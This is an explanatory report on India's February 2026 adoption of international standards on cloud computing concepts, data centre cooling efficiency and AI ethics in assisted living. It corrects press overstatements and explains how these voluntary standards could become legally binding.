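# India's 2026 standards for cloud computing, data centre cooling and AI ethics

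## What India notified in February 2026

On 18 February 2026 the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS), India's national standards body, established three international documents as Indian Standards. The first explains the concepts of cloud computing, the supply of computing power and storage over a network. The second defines the cooling efficiency ratio (CER), which compares the heat a data centre removes with the electricity it uses to remove it. The third gives guidance on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) in active assisted living (AAL), technology such as fall detectors and health monitors that helps older or disabled people live independently.

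Press coverage in March described the standards too broadly. On 4 March, Insights on India's *India’s New Standards for Cloud, Data Centre, and Ethical AI* (2026) called them the nation's "first-ever" standards for cloud computing, data centre performance and ethical AI. In the trade press, Indian Infrastructure's *India notifies standards for cloud computing, data centres and AI ethics* likewise said India had notified such standards "for the first time". BIS already had standards in all three fields. The new data centre standard covers a cooling ratio, which is only one measure of performance, and the AI guidance covers assisted living, not banks, schools or hiring. Both outlets got the legal basis right, and Insights on India correctly called the standards voluntary.

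### Standards and the bodies behind them

A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets common terms, measurements, requirements or good practice. Some standards set pass-or-fail limits for products. The three that India notified in February are less strict. They explain concepts, give a method for calculating a number, and offer ethical guidance.

Two international bodies wrote these standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) works across most fields of industry, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic technology. They run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1. Its subcommittee SC 38 deals with cloud computing, and SC 39 deals with data centres and sustainability. The IEC alone wrote the ethics document, *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Its preview is dated September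 2023 and carries the label "systems reference deliverable", a type of IEC publication that gives guidance across several products or fields.

The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) comes under the Department of Consumer Affairs and develops standards through committees of officials, companies, academics and individual experts. Committee codes in electronics and information technology begin with LITD, and LITD 31 covers cloud computing and data centres. The agenda for BIS's *11th Meeting of Cloud Computing, IT & Data Centres, LITD 31* (2024) lists a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay as chair, and members including the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (the IT ministry), Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and the United Nations Children's Fund.

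LITD 31 is also what BIS calls a national mirror committee. It puts together India's position on documents from SC 38 and SC 39, where India is a participating member and must vote. Indian experts can therefore influence a text years before BIS adopts it. At the end of 2024, they were leading several international cloud projects, including a series on managing services from more than one cloud provider.

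| Indian Standard | Subject | International committee | BIS committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| IS/ISO/IEC 22123-2 : 2023 | Cloud computing concepts | ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 38 | LITD 31 |
| IS/ISO/IEC 30134-7 : 2023 | Cooling efficiency ratio | ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 39 | LITD 31 |
| IS/IEC SRD 63416 : 2023 | Ethics of AI in active assisted living | IEC systems committee on AAL | LITD 35 |

The AI ethics document notified in February came from LITD 35, the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) committee on assisted living, which covers accessibility, the ability of different systems to work together, safety, security and privacy. The document is therefore not a general Indian code of AI ethics. BIS has a separate committee, LITD 30, which it set up in 2018 to lead its work on AI and big data (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2025).

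### How an international text becomes an Indian Standard

The ethics document has the clearest record. LITD 35 met online on 25 and 30 September 2024, a year after the IEC published the text. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *14th meeting of Active Assisted Living Sectional Committee, LITD 35* (2024), the minutes of that meeting, records that the committee decided to send four IEC documents "directly in Wide Circulation" for two months. During wide circulation, BIS invites comments on a draft. The members present came from accessibility organisations, technical institutes, a government computing centre, Tata Consultancy Services, PricewaterhouseCoopers and a meter manufacturer, and a few attended in a personal capacity.

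The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) issued the draft in March 2025 and took comments until 19 May. The draft, *Ethical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (BIS, 2025), already had the number IS/IEC SRD 63416 : 2023 on its cover, and its national foreword described the text as identical to the IEC's. In an identical adoption, BIS adds an Indian number and a foreword to an international text without changing the content. BIS can also adopt a text with changes, as with the committee's accessibility standard, IS 17802 (Part 1), which is a modified version of a European standard.

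The final step took longer than the comment period. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Program of Work* (2026) for LITD 35 still listed the ethics document as "under print" on 17 February 2026, the day before it was established. Establishment came almost seventeen months after the committee's decision.

Identical adoption leaves no room for India-specific content, and LITD 35 seems to have recognised this drawback. At the same 2024 meeting, the members set up a working group to write a technical report on assisted living "in Indian context" and listed Indian use cases as a later task. The adopted text cannot contain that work because it is the text the IEC published for all countries in 2023.

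The progress of the other two documents is harder to trace. The December 2024 agenda of LITD 31 lists both among international standards marked "N" for not adopted, and the secretariat asked members to identify which of these India needed. A year later, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Program of Work* (2025), printed on 18 December, showed that the cloud concepts draft had completed wide circulation. It does not list the cooling ratio document at any stage, though BIS established that standard two months later. The programme is probably incomplete, and its stated total of eight published standards also doesn't match the fourteen it lists.

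### The notification and its dates

The Bureau of Indian Standards (2026) announced the standards through a notification in the Gazette of India, the government's official journal. It issued the notification, with the reference HQ-PUB013/1/2020-PUB-BIS (1436), under Rule 15(1) of the 2018 rules that govern the bureau's work. The notification does not by itself oblige anyone to follow the standards.

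Four dates attach to it, and reports have mixed them up:

- 18 February 2026: BIS established the standards.
- 20 February: the date on the notification.
- 24 February: the date of the gazette issue, No. 123 of the Extraordinary series, Part III, Section 4.
- 25 February: the government published the issue electronically.

Indian Infrastructure and others gave 25 February as the date of the notification itself. It is better to cite these standards in a contract or tender by establishment date and reference number, since a search for a notification "dated 25 February" will not find the document.

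The schedule to the notification has thirteen entries, though the English version repeats the first row on its last page. The cloud, cooling and ethics documents are numbers 1, 2 and 13. The other ten are three standards on asset management, three on optical fibres, one on coaxial cables, one on the USB4 connection and two on the architecture of assisted living systems. The same decision had put the two assisted living standards and the ethics document into wide circulation.

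Five of the thirteen standards replace older editions, and BIS let both the old and new editions remain in force until 18 August 2026. For the three documents covered here, the columns for a withdrawn standard read "NA", which means that BIS did not withdraw an earlier standard in favour of the new one. This does not show that India had nothing on the subject before.

A later correction to another February notification could cause confusion. In corrigendum (1568) of 6 July 2026, the Bureau of Indian Standards (2026) amended notification (1420) of 3 February, moving the withdrawal dates of certain older standards from August 2026 to February 2027. The corrigendum does not change notification (1436), and the cloud, cooling and ethics documents have no withdrawal dates to move.

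### Two numbers for the ethics document

The gazette lists the ethics document as IS/IEC SRD 63416 : 2023, but the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Weekly Standard Bulletin* (2026) for the third week of February lists it as "IS 63416 : 2026", so readers searching the bureau's records may find it under that number.

BIS does not explain the difference in either place, but the bulletin entry looks like a mixture of its two numbering systems, with the IEC's digits and an Indian year. Under single numbering, an identical adoption keeps the international number and year, with "IS" in front. Under dual numbering, BIS assigns an Indian number and year and prints the international ones alongside. On the same page, Part 1 of the assisted living architecture also has the year 2026, while Part 2 keeps the international form, and the entries for the USB and coaxial cable standards differ from the gazette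 too. Inconsistent data entry seems more likely than a separate Indian edition, since the 2025 draft already had the gazette's number.

The gazette number is the one to cite. The "2026" in the bulletin does not mean there is a newer text than the IEC's 2023 edition. Buyers may still want to try both forms in a catalogue search.

### An ordinary act

The same bulletin lists thirty new and revised standards that BIS dated 18 February. Seventeen were medical, covering dental furnaces, spinal implants and the screw threads of spectacle frames, among other things. The other thirteen made up the notification.

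The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) published 312 new standards and 400 revised ones in March 2026 alone, bringing its collection to 22,962, according to its newsletter, *Manak Samachar* (2026). The reference numbers of its gazette notices also suggest frequent publication. BIS had reached number (1477) by 9 March, seventeen days after notification (1436), and used the same opening wording (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2026).

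Adopting international AI standards is also settled policy. Consumer Affairs Secretary Nidhi Khare said India would adopt global AI standards once the international committees had framed them, according to Outlook Business' *Global AI Ethics Standards in Works, Will be Adopted Once Finalised*. Khare counted 39 existing AI standards worldwide and 45 more in development. Under that policy, more notices of this kind will follow, and few will mark a change in government direction.

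The documents can still be useful, because a shared definition or a common way to calculate a ratio can settle an argument between a supplier and a customer even if its adoption was routine. But the notification is weak evidence for press reports that the government is laying down a new framework for India's digital economy.

### Errors about the issuer and the scope

Some reports named the wrong authority. Career Ahead's *India Introduces Cloud, Data Centre, and AI Ethics Standards* states that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued the notification on 25 February. In fact BIS issued it, and BIS answers to the Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food and Public Distribution. The mistake is understandable, because the IT ministry has a seat on LITD 31 and the subject seems to fall within its remit. But it could mislead readers about the notice, because an order from the ministry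 in charge of technology policy would suggest a regulatory programme behind it.

Other errors concern the content. Commentary in the trade press said the notification included rules on disaster recovery and data localisation (the requirement to keep data inside a country), protocols for moving data between cloud providers, standards for edge computing, which places computers close to their users, and disclosure norms for AI-generated content. None of these subjects appears in the thirteen titles in the schedule. The data localisation claim is also doubtful because BIS adopted the cloud and data centre texts under the numbering it uses for identical adoptions. ISO and IEC wrote those texts for all their member countries, so they are not where India would set its own rule on where data must stay.

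The LITD 31 agenda of December 2024 lists four areas in which the IT ministry wanted standards: security for organisations that use cloud services, protection of personal information in cloud storage, minimum requirements for data centre infrastructure, and the ability to move and connect services across several clouds. The ministry gave the last two high priority. Notification (1436) contains no standard for any of the four.

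## The cloud, data centre and AI standards India already had

By the end of 2025, BIS had published at least three standards on cloud computing, eleven on data centres and eighteen on AI and big data. The press claim of a "first" is therefore true only in the narrow sense that each of the February 2026 documents is the first Indian Standard on its particular subject. Anyone can check this in BIS's public records, though they are incomplete and misleading in a few places.

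### Cloud computing

The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) published two cloud vocabularies in 2022. IS/ISO/IEC 17788 : 2014, which also gives an overview, came out in July, and IS/ISO/IEC 22123-1 : 2021, which contains only vocabulary, followed in August. Both dates come from a BIS committee agenda, *10th Meeting of Cloud Computing, IT & Data Centres, LITD 31* (2024). BIS published a third standard, IS/ISO/IEC 19944-1 : 2020, in August 2022, which classifies the data that cloud services handle.

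The true total may be higher. In its December 2024 agenda, the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) marked ten more international cloud standards as adopted, including a three-part framework for service level agreements, which set how well a service must perform. None of the ten appears in the agenda's own list of published standards. The marks are weak evidence, because BIS also marked the 2023 edition of the vocabulary as adopted when India had only the 2021 edition.

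On 10 February 2023 ISO and IEC replaced both older vocabularies with a single text, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Cloud computing — Part 1* (2023), but India kept the old ones. This matters for anyone using the new concepts document. When the Bureau of Indian Standards (2025) circulated that document in March 2025, it was preparing to adopt a 2023 text that expands on the vocabulary, while the newest Indian vocabulary dated from 2021.

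The Bureau of Indian Standards has since fixed the mismatch. In August 2025 it issued a draft revision, *Information Technology — Cloud Computing Part 1* (2025), and took comments until 24 October. The revision changes the definition of hybrid cloud, adds terms for using several clouds at once, and defines the roles of customer, provider and partner separately from the parties that fill them. It also replaces "peer cloud service" with "secondary cloud service" and drops the definitions of confidentiality, integrity and information security.

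The finished revision is now in the catalogue as the Bureau of Indian Standards' (BIS) *Information Technology Cloud Computing Part 1*, where it is listed as superseding the 2021 edition. It was still a draft on 18 December 2025, and BIS had published it by June 2026. The Indian vocabulary and concepts documents now match, though they may not have matched on the day BIS established the concepts document.

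The new record does not list IS/ISO/IEC 17788 as superseded, and in December 2025 BIS still listed that standard as published. India may therefore still have a cloud vocabulary in force that ISO and IEC have withdrawn. A contract that refers to "the Indian Standard vocabulary for cloud computing" without a number and year could refer to either the old standard or the new one.

### Data centres

India's standards for computer buildings date back to 1986. The four-part IS 11713, a guide to the physical planning of "computer complexes", covered layout, safety, security and services. The Bureau of Indian Standards reaffirmed the guides in June 2019, but by December 2025 it had moved all four to its list of withdrawn and superseded standards. They are evidence against the claim of a "first", though they should no longer be used for design.

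Indian experts wrote those guides. The committee's other fourteen standards were all identical adoptions, so by the end of 2025 its published list contained nothing on cloud or data centres that India had written itself.

Most of the data centre standards belong to one international series, ISO/IEC 30134, which defines performance measures. The best known is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. BIS reaffirmed the PUE standard, IS/ISO/IEC 30134-2 : 2016, in March 2023, so it was already in force. At the same time, BIS reaffirmed the series overview and the measures for renewable energy, server efficiency and server utilisation.

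Six more data centre standards followed in December 2023. Three cover facilities: general concepts, power distribution and environmental control. The other three define measures of reused energy, carbon emissions (IS/ISO/IEC 30134-8 : 2022) and water use (IS/ISO/IEC 30134-9 : 2022).

By then, India had adopted Parts 1 to 6, 8 and 9 of the series. Of the nine parts that ISO and IEC had published by December 2024, it lacked only Part 7, the cooling efficiency ratio, which the February notification added. Reports that India had just introduced standard measures of data centre performance were more than two years late, because it already had seven others.

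### Artificial intelligence

Legality Simplified's *BIS Introduces Standard for AI, Plastics and Textiles* (2023) reported that a BIS notification of 17 November 2023 included an AI standard, IS/ISO/IEC TS 4213 : 2022, on measuring how well machine learning systems classify things.

The fullest inventory is the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Compendium on Standardization for Artificial Intelligence*, from June 2025. It has eighteen entries for published standards, two of which each cover a whole series. The standards cover topics including terminology, risk management, the robustness of neural networks and the life cycle of an AI system.

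Two entries bear directly on "ethical AI". The compendium lists the first, an overview of ethical and societal concerns, without an Indian prefix. The Bureau of Indian Standards' catalogue record for *Information Technology* (2022) gives the full number, IS/ISO/IEC/TR 24368 : 2022, and confirms that the text is an identical adoption. India therefore had a general document on AI ethics at least eight months before it adopted the one on assisted living.

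The second is IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023, which covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation follows to develop or use AI responsibly. BIS published it between 27 August 2024, when the head of its electronics and IT department was still asking for approval to adopt it (Garg, 2024, *Approval of Draft Indian Standards for Adoption*), and June 2025, when the compendium listed it as published.

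In September 2025 the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) circulated a draft on bias, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2025), for comment until the end of November. Ten weeks before February's supposed first standards, Kumar (2025) reported in *New BIS norms for AI, finance, infra* that BIS had notified twelve standards in one round, and called the AI ones the most significant.

### What was new in 2026

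| Field | What existed before 2026 | What BIS added in February 2026 | Gap it filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Two vocabularies (IS/ISO/IEC 17788 : 2014 and 22123-1 : 2021) and a classification of data (19944-1 : 2020) | IS/ISO/IEC 22123-2 : 2023 | A separate, detailed explanation of the concepts behind the terms |
| Data centres | PUE, carbon, water and four other measures (IS/ISO/IEC 30134 series); three facility standards (22237 series) | IS/ISO/IEC 30134-7 : 2023 | A measure of cooling on its own |
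| AI | A general ethics overview (IS/ISO/IEC/TR 24368 : 2022), a management standard (42001 : 2023) and at least sixteen other entries | IS/IEC SRD 63416 : 2023 | Ethics guidance for one use of AI, assisted living |

The narrow claim is strongest for cooling, because none of the seven earlier measures covers cooling alone. It is weakest for cloud computing, because IS/ISO/IEC 17788 already included both an overview and a vocabulary. In AI ethics, the new document is narrower than the one India already had, although the phrase "first standard for ethical AI" suggests the opposite.

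### Who chooses what to adopt

LITD 31 decides which cloud and data centre standards India needs, and LITD 30 does the same for AI. Their membership affects what gets adopted. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *LITD 31-Cloud Computing, IT & Data Centres Sectional Committee* lists 23 members as of December 2025. Amazon, Google and Oracle are still among them, but Microsoft is not. BIS classifies none of the members as a consumer group or regulator, although it gives eleven no category.

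LITD 30 is larger and has more government members. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *LITD 30-Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee* lists 35 members in December 2024, with a chair from the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. Seven were academic institutions, six were central ministries or departments, five were from industry and five were industry associations. In the compendium, BIS names consumer organisations among the groups represented, but its membership table lists none. Four members had no category, so one of them could be a consumer body. People affected by AI systems still seem to have had little say in the choice of texts.

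### What the IT ministry asked for

The ministry's list in the December 2024 agenda is a better guide to what Indian policymakers thought was missing. For each of the four subjects listed, the ministry named international texts and noted that there was no Indian Standard.

| Subject | Text the ministry named | Priority | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum requirements for data centre infrastructure | TIA-942 and Uptime | High | No standard or draft by December 2025 |
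| Moving and connecting services across clouds | ISO/IEC 19941 | High | Not adopted by December 2025; BIS had a draft on multi-cloud concepts |
| Security for organisations using cloud services | ISO/IEC 27017 | Medium | Outside LITD 31's programme; check under LITD 17 |
| Personal data in cloud storage | ISO/IEC 27018 | Medium | New Indian edition established on 23 June 2026 |

Only the request on personal data has a clear result. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2026) established the second revision of the personal data standard in June, and the previous edition, IS/ISO/IEC 27018 : 2019, stays in force until 23 December 2026. That edition was the first revision, so India had already adopted the text twice. The ministry was probably wrong to record that no Indian Standard existed.

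India had made the least progress on the two high-priority subjects. TIA-942 comes from an American industry association and Uptime is a private rating scheme, so BIS cannot simply adopt them as it does ISO and IEC texts. The three facility standards of December 2023 are the closest equivalents, but by the end of 2024 India had not adopted the parts of that series on building construction, cabling, security systems and management.

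Waiting to adopt a standard on moving between clouds may have been sensible. ISO and IEC were already revising the 2017 text that the ministry named, so an Indian adoption could have gone out of date quickly. The draft on multi-cloud concepts had completed its comment period by December 2025, but a document that explains concepts would not give customers the right to move data between providers.

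BIS had also paid for research on both subjects. A team at the National Institute of Technology in Jalandhar was testing cloud interoperability cases, and one at Vel Tech in Chennai was studying India's data centre infrastructure. BIS extended the deadlines for both projects to 30 November 2024.

### How to look up a standard

A search by number works better than a search by title, because BIS punctuates and abbreviates its titles inconsistently. The following steps would have been enough to disprove the "first" claim:

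1. Search both catalogues. The older one has a notice that standards published after 1 October 2025 are in a new portal. The three February documents and the revised cloud vocabulary all fall after that date.
2. Read the "Superseding IS" field as a reference to the past. It names the older standard that the record's standard replaced. In the old catalogue's record for the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information technology Cloud computing Part 1* (2021) the field reads "None", which is easy to misread as a sign that the 2021 edition is still current.
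3. Take the Indian date from the gazette notice or from a bulletin such as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Weekly Bulletin* (2023), which gives the day of publication. The year in an adopted standard's number is usually the international one.
4. Open the responsible committee's programme of work to find drafts and withdrawn standards, and note the date printed on it. Try neighbouring committees too. LITD 30's records would not lead anyone to the assisted living document, which belongs to LITD 35.

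Some of the catalogue's fields can't be trusted. According to the catalogue, a standard for burfi, an Indian sweet, refers to the 2021 cloud vocabulary. The record for the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology* (2023), the AI management standard, lists more than a dozen rubber and plastic hose standards as citing it. BIS has also filed the AI ethics overview under "Batteries and cells". These database errors are a reason to confirm any surprising result in the gazette.

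### How to get the text

The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) generally charges for the international standards it adopts and lets readers download those written in India. In catalogue lists such as *Environment Services*, BIS marks the adopted ISO and IEC texts "Buy" and the Indian ones "Download". Readers will probably have to pay for the three February documents, which all adopt international standards unchanged.

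The Indian edition can be cheaper than the ISO original. An Irish reseller offers a printed copy of the AI ethics overview, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology Artificial Intelligence Overview Of Ethical And Societal Concerns* (2022), for €82.30 before tax, and the original from ISO (2022) for €165, though BIS's own price may differ. The reseller's dates are less reliable. It dates the Indian edition to 1 January 2022, more than seven months before ISO published the text that India copied.

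BIS's consultation drafts cannot replace the standards because they leave out the technical content. For both the cloud concepts and the revised vocabulary, BIS circulated a foreword and a statement of scope, and referred readers to the ISO/IEC text or to its own office for the rest. Anyone who wanted to comment on the substance had to obtain the standard first.

The same reseller, however, lists ISO's cloud vocabulary, *Information technology — Cloud computing — Part 1* (2023), as free. The draft Indian revision is identical to it, and BIS asks readers only to read "International Standard" as "Indian Standard" and decimal commas as points.

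## Who must comply, and how the standards could become binding

A firm must comply with any of the three standards BIS established only if the government orders it to, a law refers to that standard, or the firm has agreed to it in a contract. By December 2026 there was no sign that any of these had happened on a national scale, though a single tender or contract could have cited the standards without being noticed.

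### What Rule 15(1) does

BIS issued the February notification under Rule 15(1) of the Government of India's *Bureau of Indian Standards Rules, 2018*, which requires it to establish Indian Standards, and to revise or withdraw them as necessary, after consulting groups such as consumers, regulators, industry and laboratories. Rule 15(2) requires BIS to do so by notice in the Gazette. Rule 15 places no duty on cloud providers, data centre operators or makers of fall detectors, and the notification contains no duty to comply and no penalty.

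Under Rule 24, Indian Standards "are voluntary and their implementation depends on adoption by concerned parties". They become binding when a contract stipulates them, legislation refers to them, or the government makes them mandatory by a specific order.

BIS follows the same procedure for a foreign standard as for one written in India. A committee circulates the draft for at least a month and considers the comments. The chair of the division council above it then adopts the text. The committee can skip circulation if it considers the matter urgent or uncontroversial, which may be why the cooling ratio document never appeared in BIS's programme of work. BIS does not have to estimate what compliance would cost Indian firms at any stage, which is a good reason not to treat the notification as a first draft of regulation.

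Establishing a standard does have some legal effects. BIS owns the copyright in every Indian Standard. Under *The Bureau of Indian Standards Act, 2016*, anyone who reproduces part of a standard without permission risks a fine of up to 500,000 rupees, with an exception for personal copies. A buyer who wants to use the official cloud definitions in a tender should therefore cite the clauses or ask BIS for permission to copy the text. BIS must also review each standard at least once every five years, so these three are due for review by February 2031.

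### Quality control orders

A quality control order is the strongest way to make a standard binding. Under section 16 of the Act, the central government can require goods, processes, systems or services to conform to a standard and to carry BIS's mark under a licence or certificate. It must first consult BIS and judge the order necessary or expedient in the public interest, or for a purpose such as health, environmental safety, fair trade or national security. For goods, section 16 covers industries listed in a 1951 Act. Section 25(3) lets the government add other goods and services, and orders commonly cite both sections.

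Two orders from 2026 show how standards usually become binding. In January the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) made certification compulsory for aluminium products that touch food. According to World Trade Scanner, large firms had until 1 October 2026 to comply, small firms until 1 January 2027 and micro enterprises until 1 April 2027, and BIS both certifies products and enforces the order. In April the government issued a similar order for electrical appliances. Mariya Paliwala reported that it exempts up to 200 imported units a year for research and development, provided the importer does not sell them.

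Anyone who sells a covered product or service without the required mark breaks section 17. The penalty is up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. The minimum fine is 200,000 rupees for a first offence and 500,000 for later ones, and the maximum is ten times the value of the goods. The managers in charge are liable along with the company, even if they did not consent to the offence. Police can act without a warrant. BIS officers can search premises and seize goods.

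Parliament wrote the fines with manufacturers in mind. The maximum fine depends on the value of the "goods or articles", or on the previous year's turnover if that value cannot be determined. It is unclear how a court would apply this to a cloud subscription.

These penalties are from the July 2024 version of the Act and may have changed. In March 2026 the government introduced a bill to soften offences and penalties in 80 central Acts, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Bill Summary*. The parliamentary committee that examined the bill's predecessor had named the BIS Act among those needing a broader review, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Select Committee Report Summary*. Readers who need the exact figures can check the official texts in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *BIS Act Rules and Regulations*.

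### Laws and licences

Parliament, a state legislature or a regulator with power to make rules can also refer to a standard in legislation. The regulator responsible for that legislation then enforces it, and the penalties come from that legislation, not the BIS Act. Rule 24 covers "legislation" but does not define the term or mention licences. A licence condition can still bind the holder, but its force comes from the law under which the regulator granted the licence.

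Draft rules from the IT ministry could give a voluntary standard legal consequences without a quality control order. According to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of AI measures, the rules would require intermediaries, the firms that host or carry other people's content, to comply with the ministry's written advisories, codes of practice and guidelines. An intermediary that failed to comply could lose its "safe harbour", the legal protection from liability for what its users post. The ministry took comments on the draft until 7 May 2026. If the rules took effect and a ministry guideline required hosts to follow an Indian Standard, hosts that didn't follow it could lose that protection, even though the standard itself remained voluntary.

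A general requirement to obey the law does not make a voluntary standard binding, because the standard is not a law. Since February 2025, for example, India's securities regulator has required the firms it supervises to make sure their AI tools comply with all applicable laws, but this doesn't oblige a stockbroker to follow BIS's AI documents.

AZB & Partners updated the tracker on 1 July 2026. Its entries for the IT ministry, the competition authority, the securities regulator and the central bank contain no reference to BIS or any of the three documents. This is modest evidence that no major regulator had taken up the ethics guidance by then. It is much weaker evidence about the cloud and cooling documents, because the tracker covers AI and would not list a data centre tender.

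### Tenders and private contracts

A government buyer can require bidders to conform to a standard. A bidder that fails to conform normally just does not get the contract. Once the buyer awards the contract, the requirement becomes a contract term and Rule 24 applies. The buyer enforces that term with the remedies the contract provides, such as withholding payment or ending the agreement.

Private firms can also make a standard binding by writing it into a contract. A hospital group could require its cloud supplier to use the terms in IS/ISO/IEC 22123-2 : 2023, or a bank could require its data centre landlord to report the cooling ratio. If the parties disagree over the contract, a court or an arbitrator decides, and the usual remedy is compensation. BIS is not involved in the dispute, and an ordinary breach of contract is not an offence under the BIS Act.

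| Route | Who decides | Who enforces | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality control order | Central government, after consulting BIS | BIS or another authorised agency | Prison, fines and seizure of goods under the BIS Act |
| Other law or licence | Legislature or regulator | The regulator for that law | Whatever that law provides, such as a fine or loss of the licence |
| Tender condition | The government buyer | The buyer | Rejection of the bid, then contract remedies after award |
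| Private contract | The two parties | A court or arbitrator | Compensation, or the remedies in the contract |

Many contracts require the supplier to meet "all applicable Indian Standards", which can lead to a dispute over voluntary standards. The supplier can argue that a voluntary standard is never "applicable" by itself, while the customer can reply that the clause would be pointless if it covered only standards that were already compulsory. The parties can avoid this by citing the standard's number and year and stating what the supplier must do, for example "report the cooling efficiency ratio every quarter, calculated under IS/ISO/IEC 30134-7 : 2023". They should also state whether a new edition will apply automatically, since BIS can keep two editions in force at once.

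### How to tell whether a firm must comply

These questions apply to each of the three documents. A "yes" to any of the first four means the firm has a duty and shows who can enforce it.

1. Does a quality control order cover the firm's product or service and name the standard?
2. Does a law, regulation or licence that applies to the firm refer to the standard?
3. Has the firm entered a tender, or joined an approved supplier list, whose terms require it?
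4. Has the firm signed a contract that requires it, including a subcontract that passes on a customer's conditions?
5. Has the firm advertised that it conforms? If so, it may have broken the BIS Act even if it had no duty to follow the standard.

A cloud provider that wants to host records for a government department normally starts with empanelment, in which the IT ministry puts it on an approved list. The ministry had empanelled 30 providers by September 2026, according to a government factsheet reported in IANS's *India's cloud data capacity projected to grow nearly 4-5 times by 2030* (2026). They include Jio, Tata Consultancy Services and the state-owned telecoms company BSNL, as well as the Indian arms of Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

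The quality control orders of 2026 probably do not apply to a cloud provider. They concern manufactured goods such as aluminium foodware and electrical appliances, and none of those described here covers cloud services. The provider should also check the rules for intermediaries if it hosts other people's content, and any sector rules that apply to the data, such as those for banks.

Whether a provider must comply will usually depend on the terms on which the ministry empanelled it and on the department's tender. Empanelment makes an Indian Standard binding only if the terms require it. Those terms are likely to focus on the subjects the ministry raised with BIS in 2024, such as security and personal data, which are not the main concern of any of the three new documents.

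If the tender cites the cloud concepts document, the provider will have little extra work, because it only has to use a set of definitions. Providing the cooling ratio would take more work, especially for a provider that rents space in someone else's building. That provider would need meter readings from the landlord, and before bidding it would have to add a duty to supply them to the lease. The landlord would then have a duty too, even though it never saw the tender.

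A tender may cite the ISO or IEC number instead of the Indian one. This makes almost no practical difference to the provider, since the texts are identical and the contract binds the provider either way.

The terms for government work could soon change. Cobrapost, a small news outlet, reported in *India Works On "Sovereign Cloud", Consults Tech Giants Amazon, Google, Apple* (2026) that the government was consulting the three companies about a "sovereign cloud" in September 2026. It linked the plan to India's heavy dependence on American cloud companies. Such a scheme would need agreed terms for who controls the data and the equipment, and the concepts document would be an obvious source for some of them. The government has not said that it will use the document.

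### The risk in claiming conformity

Firms that have no duty to follow a standard can still be penalised for claiming without certification that they meet it. Section 17(2) of India's 2016 Act prohibits public claims that a product or service conforms to an Indian Standard unless the firm has a certificate or licence from BIS or another approved authority. The ban covers claims in advertisements, sales leaflets, price lists "or the like", and is not limited to compulsory standards. The penalties are the same as for selling a product without a compulsory mark, including a possible prison term.

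A data centre company that claims on its website to conform to IS/ISO/IEC 30134-7 without a certificate is therefore taking a legal risk. Publishing the ratio and describing how the company measured it, without using the word "conforms", is safer, although even naming the standard as the method could lead to a dispute. Section 17(2) covers only Indian Standards, so a claim about the ISO document seems to fall outside it. That is an odd result when the two texts are the same, and a cautious firm would take legal advice before relying on it.

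A statement in a confidential bid is probably not a "public claim", but a buyer should still ask what evidence supports it. If a supplier offers a certificate of conformity with the concepts or ethics documents, the supplier should also have to explain what the certifier checked.

### Could a quality control order work here?

Section 16 of the Act covers services and systems, and the Act's definitions are wide enough to include a cloud subscription, a data centre or a network of sensors in an older person's home. Guidelines and definitions also count as standards if they contain "precise criteria". Making these standards binding is still difficult, because an order makes a certificate or mark compulsory, and BIS can grant one only after a firm has shown that it meets specified requirements.

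The cloud concepts document defines terms such as "hybrid cloud" and contains almost no requirements for firms to meet. The government could give a definition legal force without any certificates by using it in a law about something else, such as where public bodies may store records.

The ethics document would be hard to enforce because its guidance calls for judgement about a particular device and its user, and two competent reviewers could disagree. An order requiring fall detectors to meet a product standard with test limits would be much easier to enforce. It could address failures such as missed falls or flat batteries, but it would do little about consent or surveillance in the home.

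The cooling standard is the best candidate for becoming binding. It gives a method for calculating a ratio but sets no minimum, so the government would have to set one. The government could do this under Section 16 through "essential requirements", which it can express as values to be achieved to protect health, safety or the environment. An order could set a minimum cooling ratio and name the Indian Standard as the way to measure it.

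Such an order would still have a gap, because the ban in section 17 covers only making, importing, selling, leasing and similar commercial acts. It applies to a company that rents out server space, but it may not apply to a bank that cools its own servers in its own building. The government would also have to choose a minimum that was fair to data centres in both hot, humid cities and cool ones. An energy or environmental law would probably work better, since it could apply to the building regardless of who owns the servers.

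A 2019 government order already regulates air conditioners and hermetic compressors, the sealed pumps that drive many cooling units, including some in data centres. BIS can test a compressor before it goes on sale, but a buyer can learn little from that test about how efficiently the whole site removes heat, which also depends on the building, the weather and how full the server racks are.

### India is loosening its quality control orders

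The government has been easing this kind of compulsion since 2025. In November of that year the Ministry of Chemicals and Fertilisers withdrew fourteen orders on materials for plastics and textiles. The compressor order shows how the government relaxes an order without withdrawing it. In an amendment of 8 May 2026, DPIIT exempted some imports by equipment manufacturers until 31 March 2027. The size of the exemption depends on the type of compressor:

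| Compressor | Exempt imports, as a share of 2024–25 imports |
|---|---|
| Reciprocating, under two tons of refrigeration, for refrigerators | 40% |
| Rotary, under two tons, for air conditioners and heat pumps | 30% |
| Scroll and rotary, two tons and above | 90% |
| Rotary, two tons and above, for variable refrigerant flow systems | 100% |

A "ton" here is a unit of cooling power, not weight. Manufacturers that use the exemption must keep monthly records and give the government a plan for making the parts in India. The larger exemptions apply to the larger machines, which suggests that Indian factories could not yet supply enough of them.

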